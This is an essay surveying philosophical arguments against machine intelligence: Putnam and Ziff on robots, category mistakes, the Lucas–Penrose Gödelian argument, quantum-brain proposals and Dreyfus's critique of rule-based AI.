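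Ziff had put a new argument to Putnam in conversation. Suppose something looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears and vacuum tubes. People would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant, so structure rather than behaviour decides whether a thing is alive. Oscar is plainly a mechanism, so he is not alive and therefore cannot be conscious.

Putnam answered that we naturally judge plants by their structure because they hardly behave at all, but that the organisation of behaviour counts for much more in something that acts like a human being. With a robot, the two criteria conflict, and Putnam thought this explains why some people find it obvious that a robot is a mere machine, while others find it equally obvious that it is a form of life. He also imagined an android with the same psychology and programming as the robot Oscar, but made of something soft, like protoplasm.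 On Ziff's account, the android might be alive and conscious while Oscar was neither. Putnam doubted that the meaning of "alive" forces English speakers to say that.

Putnam also replied that if "a living robot" were a contradiction, no English speaker could imagine a robot in love, just as nobody can imagine a married bachelor. Readers of science fiction imagine such robots all the time. This is good evidence that the phrase isn't an obvious contradiction, though people can seem to imagine things that turn out to be impossible, such as the program H that always predicts whether another program will halt.

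According to Putnam, the phonograph argument doesn't account for robots that learn. Turing's best answer to Lovelace had also relied on machines that learn. If a robot brought up among humans invents a joke, its programmer didn't write the joke. The argument also proves too much, because if people discovered that superintelligent creators had made them and had foreseen everything they would ever say, it would imply that people had never been conscious.

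In the same paper, Putnam identified a gap in Ryle's account of knowing something as being disposed to say and do the appropriate things. People deliberately answer a question correctly only if they both know the answer and want to give it. Knowledge therefore can't be explained through behaviour without mentioning desire, or desire without mentioning knowledge, so neither state reduces to behaviour. Putnam concluded that mental states have to be characterised partly by their relations to one another, and he saw no reason why a robot couldn't have internal states related in the same way.

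Putnam thought the question of whether Oscar is conscious calls for "a decision and not for a discovery", and that until people make the decision, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. To argue for this, he imagined that the robots build robots of their own, which he wrote as ROBOTS, and that the robot philosophers ask whether ROBOTS really have sensations. These philosophers know everything about how a ROBOT is built and how its psychology works, and Putnam saw no reason to believe in a further fact hidden from them. They only have to decide whether to treat ROBOTS as fellow speakers, and he thought people are in the same position towards robots. Putnam preferred to count Oscar as conscious, because he thought discriminating by the softness or hardness of a body's parts was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

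Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote" and doubted that a robot's psychology could be the same as ours in the way Putnam assumed. One can also doubt that people could settle questions of consciousness by a decision, since whether somebody is in pain doesn't seem to depend on whether others accept them as a speaker. The dispute about AGI doesn't depend on the answer, because Ziff and Putnam both began with a machine that acts as people do and disagreed about how to describe it. Even if Ziff was right, he took for granted the capabilities that define AGI.

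### Whether brains think

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists make a category mistake when they write, as they often do, that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. Following Wittgenstein's §281, they held that only a whole human being or animal can do these things. They called the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, a brain neither sees nor is blind, and no experiment could show that it thinks, because the claim that it does makes no sense.

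Bennett and Hacker's principle does not rule out thinking machines. If it is nonsense to say that a brain thinks, it must also be nonsense to say that a processor does. But people think, and they need their brains to do it, so a processor might likewise enable a whole machine to think without doing any thinking itself. Under this principle, the question is whether the robot thinks, not whether its chip does. The answer depends on whether the robot is enough like a human being, which Wittgenstein left open.

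The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in a debate published as *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He agreed that descriptions of people differ from descriptions of their parts, and had drawn that distinction himself in 1969. But he thought that what parts of the brain do is enough like guessing, deciding and believing to justify extending those words to them. Whether the likeness is close enough depends on what the parts do, so scientists have to investigate it. He also challenged Bennett and Hacker to show where their rules of usage came from. Putnam had similarly complained that neither side in the argument over Oscar had said which rule of English anyone was breaking.

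Bennett and Hacker's best answer was that neuroscientists stretch the words inconsistently, saying that the brain "believes" something in a thin sense and then drawing conclusions that would follow only in the ordinary sense. This is a fair warning about machines too. If "the model knows French" means that it translates French well, it doesn't follow that the model remembers learning French or enjoys speaking it. The warning is about what people may infer from a stretched word, so it doesn't limit how well a machine can translate.

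### Why "the number two is green" sounds wrong

All of these arguments use the oddness of a sentence to support a conclusion about machines, so it matters why such sentences are odd. Philosophers and linguists have several theories, which Ofra Magidor reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

One theory says that a category mistake breaks a rule of grammar, and another says that it has no meaning. Magidor objects to both because whether a sentence sounds odd can depend on the situation. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen and strange if the speaker is thinking about the number two, but its grammar and meaning are the same in both cases. The objection fits Turing's game well. An interrogator who says, "The witness on the left is thinking about my question," speaks ordinary English if the witness is a person, and the sentence doesn't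 lose its meaning if the witness turns out to be a machine.

Another theory is that category mistakes have a meaning but are neither true nor false, which is also what Putnam said about "Oscar is conscious". The encyclopedia reports a difficulty that Timothy Williamson raised for this kind of view. Take two principles that seem hard to deny, where *p* stands for any claim:

- The claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*.
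- The claim that *p* is false if and only if not *p*.

Suppose that some claim *p* is neither true nor false. The first principle gives "not *p*" because *p* isn't true, and the second gives "not not *p*" because *p* isn't false. These results contradict each other, so defenders of the theory have to give up one of the principles. Putnam could perhaps avoid the problem by saying that "Oscar is conscious" makes no definite claim until people decide how to use the words, so the principles have nothing to apply to.

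Magidor's own account treats category mistakes as failed presuppositions. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and sounds wrong to anyone who thinks he never did. In the same way, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. The evidence comes from conditional sentences. "If Jack was murdered, it was Jill who murdered him" sounds fine even to people who don't know whether there was a murder, because the first half supplies the presupposition that someone murdered him. Similarly, "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much less odd than "the number two is green" alone. However, the account doesn't easily explain why category mistakes feel so different from other failed presuppositions.

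On this account, new information can remove the oddness. Once a mathematician explains that polynomials can be prime as well as numbers, "this polynomial is prime" is an ordinary sentence. "If machines can think, this one is thinking about chess" also sounds fine. So if Magidor is right, the oddness of "this machine is thinking" isn't evidence that listeners' assumptions about machines are true. Ryle had hoped to use category mistakes to work out which basic kinds of thing there are, but Magidor notes that philosophers no longer actively pursue that project.

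### Flying, swimming and computing

English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, as birds do, but not that submarines swim. Slate's *The Challenge of Determining Whether an A.I. Is Sentient* (2016) uses fish and submarines to illustrate doubts about whether a robot that pulls away from heat has anything like human experience. Those doubts are reasonable, but the same example counts against doubts about capability, because submarines cross oceans under water whatever verb people use. In Russian the ordinary verb for swimming, *plavat'*, also applies to ships and submarines. A Russian and an English engineer may disagree about whether a submarine "swims" and still agree about its speed, range and depth.

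The word "computer" shows how a word for people can become a word for machines. Until the 1940s a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living, often for an observatory or an army. In his 1936 paper, Turing refers to "the computer" as "he". The name later passed to the electronic machines that replaced these workers. Someone in 1936 could have objected that a computing machine was a category mistake, because computing means following rules and only people follow rules, but this objection would not have delayed the development of the machines.

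This example also partly supports the critics. Few people think that an electronic computer understands arithmetic as a good clerk did, so the word "computer" still refers to the task but no longer implies understanding. Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, remarks that most designers of the first computers intended them only for huge, mindless computations. The meaning of "intelligent" may change in a similar way. If it does, the critics will be right about the change in meaning, but a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks will still exist.

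Some of the oddness of saying that a machine thinks may come from the word "machine" rather than "think". In the early 1950s, Wolfe Mays suggested in *Can Machines Think* that it might be better to drop "machine", with its overtones of "clanging metal", and use a neutral word such as "artifice". He pointed out that machines that do logic are very different from steam engines and looms.

### What the charge would have to show

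The charge of a category mistake rules out AGI only if "intelligent" can never properly apply to a machine and a machine has to deserve the word to count as AGI. Defining AGI by capability removes the second premise, since anyone can check whether a machine has learned Karakalpak without calling it intelligent. If a critic objects that machines don't really "learn" a language, one can say instead that the machine produces sounds that native speakers accept as answers to their questions. Further objections of this kind can be met the same way, until the claim describes only sounds and movements, and nobody thinks it is a category mistake to say that a machine produces sounds.

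A critic who believes that no machine will ever produce those sounds needs a reason about machines, such as a limit on what they can compute or learn. The category charge doesn't provide one, and it seems hard to make more precise. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) found that "category error" arguments can be classified but are hard to express formally.

Some acts would require people's agreement however capable a machine was. A machine couldn't marry, for example, without the necessary legal status. The same is true of voting and perhaps of making a binding promise. Putnam was right that a decision is needed in these cases. But these acts are not intellectual tasks in the sense that matters for AGI, and a legislature could change the machine's status without changing its abilities.

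So the "wrong category" reading of the table and the watermelon fails as an argument against AGI, though it may be right that people should not call a capable machine intelligent.

### How people rank nonsense

The watermelon comparison still convinces many people, and some experiments on nonsense suggest why. In *Making Sense of Nonsense*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) asked whether people find some inconceivable events more inconceivable than others. They distinguished these from merely impossible events. People can picture levitating a rock by magic, even though it's impossible, but no one can picture hanging a coat on a yawn, at least not literally.

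In the first experiment, participants ranked fifteen phrases from most to least likely, taking them literally. One group ranked impossible events, such as smashing a pumpkin using a leaf. Another ranked inconceivable ones, such as packing a suit inside a groan. In an earlier study, at least 75% of participants had put each of these phrases in the expected class. A third group ranked phrases made of invented words, to check whether the task itself produces agreement. In the table, a Friedman statistic above 23.7 means a group agreed more than chance would normally explain. The last column shows how closely the average rankings of two random halves of the group matched, where 1 is a perfect match.

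| Phrases ranked | Participants | Friedman statistic | Match between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible events | 83 | 210.1 | 0.91 |
| Inconceivable events | 66 | 104.2 | 0.79 |
| Invented words | 50 | 18.1 | 0.16 |

People rank inconceivable events by likelihood too, though they agree less about them than about impossible ones. On average, they ranked docking a boat using a lesson as the likeliest, at 3.7, and growing flowers inside a sneeze as the least likely, at 8.9. Participants had to choose an order, so they could rank an event as likeliest without thinking it could happen, but they tended to choose similar orders.

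One possible explanation was that some of the phrases make better metaphors. In a second experiment, 36 people rated how well the same inconceivable phrases worked as metaphors. They agreed fairly well with one another, but their ratings had almost no relation to the likelihood rankings (a correlation of 0.05).

The third experiment tested whether the rankings depend on how far apart people mentally classify two kinds of thing. The researchers used a tree that divides things into concrete and abstract, then concrete things into animate and inanimate, and abstract things into numbers and quantities. A shirt surprised by a news article puts an inanimate thing where an animate one belongs, which is a short move in the tree. The number 13 writing a play puts an abstract thing there, which is a longer move. The 56 participants ranked the short moves as more likely than the long ones, and sensible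 sentences as more likely than both. Hu and colleagues suggest that people try to make sense of a nonsensical phrase by reinterpreting it, and find this easier when the two kinds are close. The short moves may also have seemed less nonsensical. In a preliminary test with a larger set of sentences, people called 68% of the short moves "total nonsense", compared with 84% and 89% for the two groups of long ones.

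The list of impossible events included "turning an apple into a cherry", which people ranked fourteenth out of fifteen, ahead of only a holiday on the sun. The researchers didn't ask about a table turning into a watermelon, but that is the same sort of event, so people would probably call it impossible rather than nonsensical.

The results also suggest why it is persuasive. Most people classify tables and watermelons as very different kinds of things, and computers and minds too. If people judge how likely a change is partly by that difference, turning a table into a watermelon or a computer into a mind will seem hopeless before they have thought about how it might happen. But how far apart we classify two things is a poor guide to whether one can become the other. A caterpillar looks much more like a worm than like a moth, so someone who had never seen a cocoon would probably think it more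 likely to become a worm.

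## From 1961: Gödel's theorem as an argument against machine minds

To show that no machine can match human intelligence, a critic has to name something people can do and prove that no machine can do it. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas offered such an argument, based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Lucas claimed that for any machine, there is a statement of arithmetic that the machine can never prove but that people can see is true. If he was right, mathematics rules out a machine with all the abilities of a human mind, just as it rules out a program that always predicts whether other programs will finish.

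### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules must be exact enough that a mechanical procedure can check whether any sequence of formulas is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1.

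Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system F that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic, G(F), that F cannot prove. G(F) amounts to "I am not provable in F", and Gödel constructed it in three steps.

He began by giving every formula a number. For example, let the symbol 0 have code 1 and the symbol = have code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the number

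$$2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 90,$$

and factorising 90 recovers the formula. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way.

Next, he expressed provability in arithmetic. Because checking a proof is mechanical, there is a relation between numbers that holds exactly when *y* is the number of a proof of formula number *x*. "Formula *x* is not provable in F" then becomes the statement that no number *y* is related to *x* in this way. Whenever two particular numbers are related in this way, F can prove that they are.

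The last step makes a statement refer to itself. The diagonal of a formula with a gap in it is the sentence produced by putting the formula's own number into the gap. The formula "The diagonal of formula number __ is not provable in F" has some number, *n*, so its diagonal is "The diagonal of formula number *n* is not provable in F". That sentence is about the diagonal of formula *n*, which is the sentence itself, so it is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

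If F proved G(F), it would also prove that G(F) is provable, because proofs can be checked within F, and this would contradict G(F). So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true. Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption to show that F cannot prove the negation of G(F) either, but the argument about minds rests only on the first half of the theorem, as Feferman (1995) points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*.

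By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which it can't do if it is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas argued roughly as follows:

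1. A machine has a finite number of basic assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

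An engineer might respond by adding G(F) to the machine as a new axiom. Lucas answered that this makes a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences automatically would be following a definite rule, so the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence too. This would supply what the comparison with the table lacks, because each improvement produces a better formal system with the same weakness as every other.

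Turing had already considered the objection from Gödel's theorem in 1950. He replied that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has scored a petty triumph over that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas answered, correctly as far as it goes, that if the mind is a machine, it is some particular machine, so it would be enough to show that each particular machine fails.

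Lucas thought machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer rather trivial. He allowed that engineers might simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour and denied only that one machine could simulate all of it.

### Knowing that the system is consistent

Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. To assert G(F) outright, as step 3 requires, a person must also know that F is consistent.

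It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Let F be ordinary arithmetic with one extra axiom, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured this in 1742, and nobody had proved it when Lucas wrote. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation can confirm a counterexample, so F is inconsistent. If it is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. Anyone who could tell that G(F) is true would therefore have settled Goldbach's conjecture, and following Gödel's proof isn't enough to do that.

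Putnam made the general objection in his 1960 essay *Minds and Machines*. A person can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove this too, and nothing guarantees that the person can prove the machine is consistent. Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested, in conversation, that people may be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such machines, since an inconsistent system can prove anything.

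Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. Someone who notices a contradiction in their beliefs gives something up, whereas an inconsistent system would go on to prove that 0 = 1. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The first point is plausible, but it covers only contradictions that people have noticed. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. On the second point, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* fairly answers that we may have to assume we are consistent and still be wrong.

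Machines can also correct themselves. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that provisionally accepts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to contradictions. He answers that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method would defeat it as well. But the theorem applies to statements that a system proves once and for all. A simple program could label every formal system "consistent", search for contradictions, and withdraw the label whenever it finds one. It would eventually remove every wrong label and never remove a right one, so it would accept the Gödel sentence of every consistent system and never take it back. Like people, it would lack certainty, because it could never confirm that a particular label was final.

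### Which machine am I?

Paul Benacerraf set out in 1967 to find what Gödel's theorems really do imply about minds. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003), a reprint of that paper, Benacerraf derives a contradiction from three assumptions about himself and some machine W:

- He can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- He can prove that he can prove everything W can.
- W can prove everything he can.

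Benacerraf assumes that whatever he can prove is true. The second assumption then implies that he can prove W is consistent, and the third implies that W can prove this too. But no consistent machine with basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so W is inconsistent, and therefore Benacerraf is too.

Lucas would reject the third assumption and conclude that no machine matches him. Benacerraf points out that rejecting either of the other two works just as well. Perhaps Lucas is a machine whose program is too complicated for him to work out. Watching the machine's output wouldn't let him construct its Gödel sentence, because that requires the program.

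This does not rule out a person discovering their own program in the laboratory. Shapiro (2006) notes in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* that a person who is a certain machine cannot *prove* with mathematical certainty that they are that machine, but might have very good inductive evidence for it.

Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that he had offered "a schema of disproof" and not a direct proof. His opponent must first name a specific machine, and Lucas then refutes the claim that it matches him. But a machine could match Lucas even if nobody could name it. Lucas also accepted Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

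### A sentence that Anna cannot assert

People run into a similar limit. Suppose a woman called Anna considers this sentence:

> Anna will never sincerely assert this sentence.

If Anna sincerely asserts the sentence, it is false. So if she asserts only truths, she never asserts it, and it is true. Her brother can see this and say so, and even a simple printer can print the sentence. Anna can follow the reasoning too, and can safely say, "If I assert only truths, that sentence is true." But if she asserts the sentence without that condition, she makes it false.

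Nobody would conclude that Anna's brother has a power of insight that she lacks. Whiteley replied to Lucas in this way in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), saying he thought Lucas's argument looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". The example usually associated with Whiteley is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

Roger Penrose, the mathematician and physicist who later defended Lucas's argument, called comparisons of this kind a travesty because such sentences resemble the paradox "This sentence is false". He had a point, since Gödel's sentence is ordinary arithmetic and Anna's is about her own behaviour. But if some program produced exactly the statements Anna could ever prove, there would also be an arithmetical sentence that she couldn't prove and her brother perhaps could. The two sides disagree about whether any such program exists, and her brother's success can't settle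 that question.

### Penrose's two versions

Penrose's first version, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), uses Turing's work on halting. Suppose mathematicians use a procedure A to certify that computations never stop, and A never certifies one that does stop. Someone can then use an argument like the one against the halting predictor to construct a computation that never stops but that A cannot certify. Mathematicians who know that A is reliable can see that this computation never stops, so they can do more than A. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any "knowably sound" algorithm, meaning one they could know never gives false results.

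Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts that conclusion but doesn't think it threatens AI, because people might use a sound algorithm without being able to establish that it is sound. Penrose had argued that we could always establish this by checking the algorithm's axioms and rules one by one. Chalmers answers that a program simulating a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent list, but its rules might be as hard to understand as the simulation.

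In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) called such an unknowable algorithm far-fetched. He argued that evolution would hardly have given our ancestors a procedure that could handle advanced set theory, and more plausibly favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But an advocate of AI can say that evolution favoured a general capacity to *learn*, which helped with hunting and later also worked for set theory. Nothing in the evolutionary story requires that capacity to be uncomputable.

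The second version appeared in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and Penrose complained that almost all his critics had missed it. In simplified form, the mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the methods of proof available to me. For short, "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. On the same supposition, so is F′, which is F with the extra axiom "I am F".
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
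4. But I have just established G(F′) using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which are exactly the resources of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

In this version, the mathematician does not need to inspect F. She infers that F is sound from her belief that her own methods are sound, so the argument would still apply if F were too complicated for anyone to understand. It would even rule out Shapiro's laboratory discovery, because accepting "I am F" would lead to a contradiction.

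Chalmers found none of the usual flaws in this argument and blamed the claim that I *know* my methods are sound. He showed that this claim causes trouble even for a mind that is not a machine. Suppose a thinker can do arithmetic, knows what she believes, knows that she draws simple logical consequences, and is certain that her beliefs are free of contradiction. Gödel's method yields a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". She can then reason:

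- If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I don't, because that follows from S.
- My beliefs would then contradict each other, and I am certain that they do not.
- So I do not believe S. That is what S amounts to, so S is true.

She now believes S and has contradicted herself. The contradiction doesn't depend on her being a computer, so Chalmers concluded that we should give up the certainty that we are sound rather than the idea that our reasoning is computable.

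Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if we restrict the beliefs in question to statements that a particular computation never stops. The sentence S is not such a statement, so a reasoner who gives verdicts only on statements of this type can trust them without contradiction. This answers Chalmers's proof as it stands, but it is doubtful whether the new argument still works under this restriction. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, thinks the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, likewise finds that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about those same notions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly.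 It also finds a theory in which Penrose's broader strategy works, but only by exploiting what it calls a pathological feature.

Penrose also answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and its error went unnoticed for eleven years. Penrose said that such errors can be corrected and that he was describing an ideal standard, which mathematicians can recognise and approach. He warned that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is fundamentally unsound puts all of science in danger. But mathematicians can doubt that their methods are perfect without thinking them fundamentally unsound, just as an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere.

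In his review, Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen his conviction. He found several errors in its logic, though he thought correcting them would leave the main argument intact. He saw a better reason in how mathematicians work, since they find proofs through insight, inspiration and rules of thumb, not by generating every possible proof until the right one turns up. Mathematicians do work this way, but that only counts against machines that search blindly, and the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 make it hard to maintain that machines cannot find proofs in other ways.

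### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. The problems he had in mind concern whole-number solutions to certain equations.

Suppose some machine outputs everything that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove. If that output is consistent, the machine has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the mathematician can never prove. So either no such machine exists, or there are mathematical truths that the mathematician can never prove. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I (2018)* stresses that this conclusion is weaker than what Lucas and Penrose claimed. Gödel probably favoured the first alternative, but his theorem doesn't exclude the second, and it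 wouldn't be very surprising if some problems were beyond us. According to Krajewski (2020), it also follows that we cannot prove that we are consistent.

### Uncomputable physics in the brain

Penrose thought the mind depends on the brain, so his argument had to cover physics as well as logic. If the laws governing a brain are computable, a computer could simulate the brain and produce the same proofs. He therefore concluded that some process in the brain follows laws that no computer can simulate.

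Current quantum mechanics doesn't provide such laws. An ordinary computer can calculate its predictions, though often very slowly. Randomness alone doesn't help, since a computer that uses random numbers still cannot reliably solve the halting problem. Penrose acknowledged that he needed a theory nobody had yet discovered.

He did suggest where to look. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition of two arrangements of matter collapse into one of them after a time of about

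$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics and *E*<sub>G</sub> measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. The more matter is displaced, the sooner the collapse. The formula gives only the time. Penrose added the further hypothesis that something uncomputable determines which arrangement results.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. They suggested that superpositions spread across many of the proteins in these tubes, and that a moment of consciousness occurs when such a superposition collapses.

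The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last. Collisions and electrical forces from surrounding molecules destroy them, a process called decoherence. He estimated that this takes about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules and 10⁻²⁰ seconds in firing neurons, whereas thought takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Even the longer decoherence time is ten billion times shorter than the fastest thought.

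Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with superpositions spread over much larger distances than theirs. They calculated that the superpositions in their own model would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a gel around the microtubules might make them last a thousand times longer, which would be enough for their theory. Their reply therefore depends on the brain actually providing this protection, which a calculation can't show.

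Experiments have since given the proposal some indirect support. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that networks of molecules in microtubules show a collective quantum effect when they emit ultraviolet light, even at room temperature. The same year, Sana Khan and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. In 2025 Michael Wiest, who worked on the rat study, argued that results like these support a quantum theory of consciousness. But the light effect lasts far less time than a thought, and the drug could delay unconsciousness through ordinary chemistry.

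Evidence about the collapse itself is less encouraging. Sandro Donadi and colleagues used a detector deep under an Italian mountain to look for the faint radiation that the simplest version of gravitational collapse should produce. In 2020 they reported too little radiation for that version to be right, though versions that predict none remain possible. None of these experiments tested whether anything in the brain is uncomputable, which is the question that matters for AGI.

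Even if Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might build a device that uses the same physics. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation, but of a kind that a Turing machine cannot carry out. Lucas similarly conceded that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might come to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer count as a machine. Both arguments are aimed at ordinary computers and leave open whether people could make another sort of intelligent artefact.

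### What AGI would have to do

An AGI running on an ordinary computer has to match human abilities, and these don't include infallible knowledge of one's own consistency. Logicians can recognise that the Gödel sentences of systems they understand well, such as ordinary arithmetic, are true. Computers can do this too, by proving the sentence in a stronger system, and Lawrence Paulson has used a computer to check proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. When a system is too complicated for anyone to judge its consistency, human experts can't tell whether its Gödel sentence is true either.

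Lucas would say that his argument concerns what humans could do in principle, not what they manage in practice. That is a reasonable way to argue about the nature of the mind, but AGI is measured against real people, who forget, make mistakes and die after proving a finite number of theorems. Even if Lucas's argument were sound, an AGI's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence need not stop it from doing mathematics, medicine or law as well as people do.

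Penrose expected the difference to show up in performance. He wrote in 1996 that a computer without genuine understanding would usually "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning, and that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage easy, intelligent-sounding dialogue. Language models now do this well enough that many interrogators take them for people. Harder questioning still exposes some of them, so his first prediction may hold for a while, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think it always will.

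## From 1965: Dreyfus, common sense and knowledge that cannot be written down

Putnam and Ziff imagined robots that act exactly like people and argued about how to describe them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, thought both men assumed far too much. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he asked the more modest question of how far anyone could program a digital computer to do things that children do, such as playing games, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He concluded that researchers were already close to the limit.

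According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus found that work on AI kept starting well and then stalling. In 1960 a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner. American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, but Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now thought the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was grim.

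Researchers still described their results as progress towards human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that by this standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Each branch does bring the climber closer to the moon, but he can go no higher than the top of the tree. This is a better comparison than the table and the watermelon because it separates the method, climbing, from the goal of reaching the moon, which people can achieve in other ways.

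### Noticing and counting

Dreyfus's best example was a chess player thinking aloud, who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then worked through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and he agreed that computers can count out. But the player can't have found the undefended piece by checking every possibility, because Newell and his colleagues had themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's attention, makes one area look promising.

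Dreyfus described two related abilities: telling a problem's essential features from its inessential ones, and coping with ambiguity without having to remove all of it. He then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on such abilities.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Programmable |
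| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading typed pages | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs that no fixed procedure can find | Slight progress at most |
| Non-formal | Real translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable |

Dreyfus wrote that significant progress on the last two kinds would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only known example was the brain.

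Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed the field's optimism to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like on–off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge as formal logical relations.
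- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of any situation.

Dreyfus thought the evidence about nerve cells already counted against the first. Against the others, he argued that every rule for using facts needs a further rule, without end. For example, what a knife means depends on whether people are having dinner, performing an operation or fighting, so a program needs a rule for recognising the situation. But it has to recognise the situation from features such as knives, so it needs another rule for picking out which features matter, and the same problem arises for that rule.

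People avoid this regress, according to Dreyfus, because they are always already in a situation, which they carry over from a moment ago. Their bodies and needs also make some things matter and others not. He and his brother later applied this idea to skill. A beginner follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert has practised so much that the right action comes without any rule. The argument as a whole runs roughly as follows:

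1. Acting intelligently requires knowing what matters in a situation.
2. People know this through their bodies, needs and practice, without consulting rules.
3. A program that applies written rules to separate facts needs further rules to tell it what matters, and then rules for those rules.
4. So nobody will produce human intelligence by writing more rules and facts.

This supplies a premise for the "wrong method" reading of the watermelon comparison. It rules out making a machine intelligent with hand-written rules, but not every other method. Dreyfus noted in 1972 that a computer can simulate a large network of randomly connected nerve cells, and that he was not criticising programs of that kind. He left open whether a "child computer" could learn its way to intelligence. He also saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were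 enough like ours.

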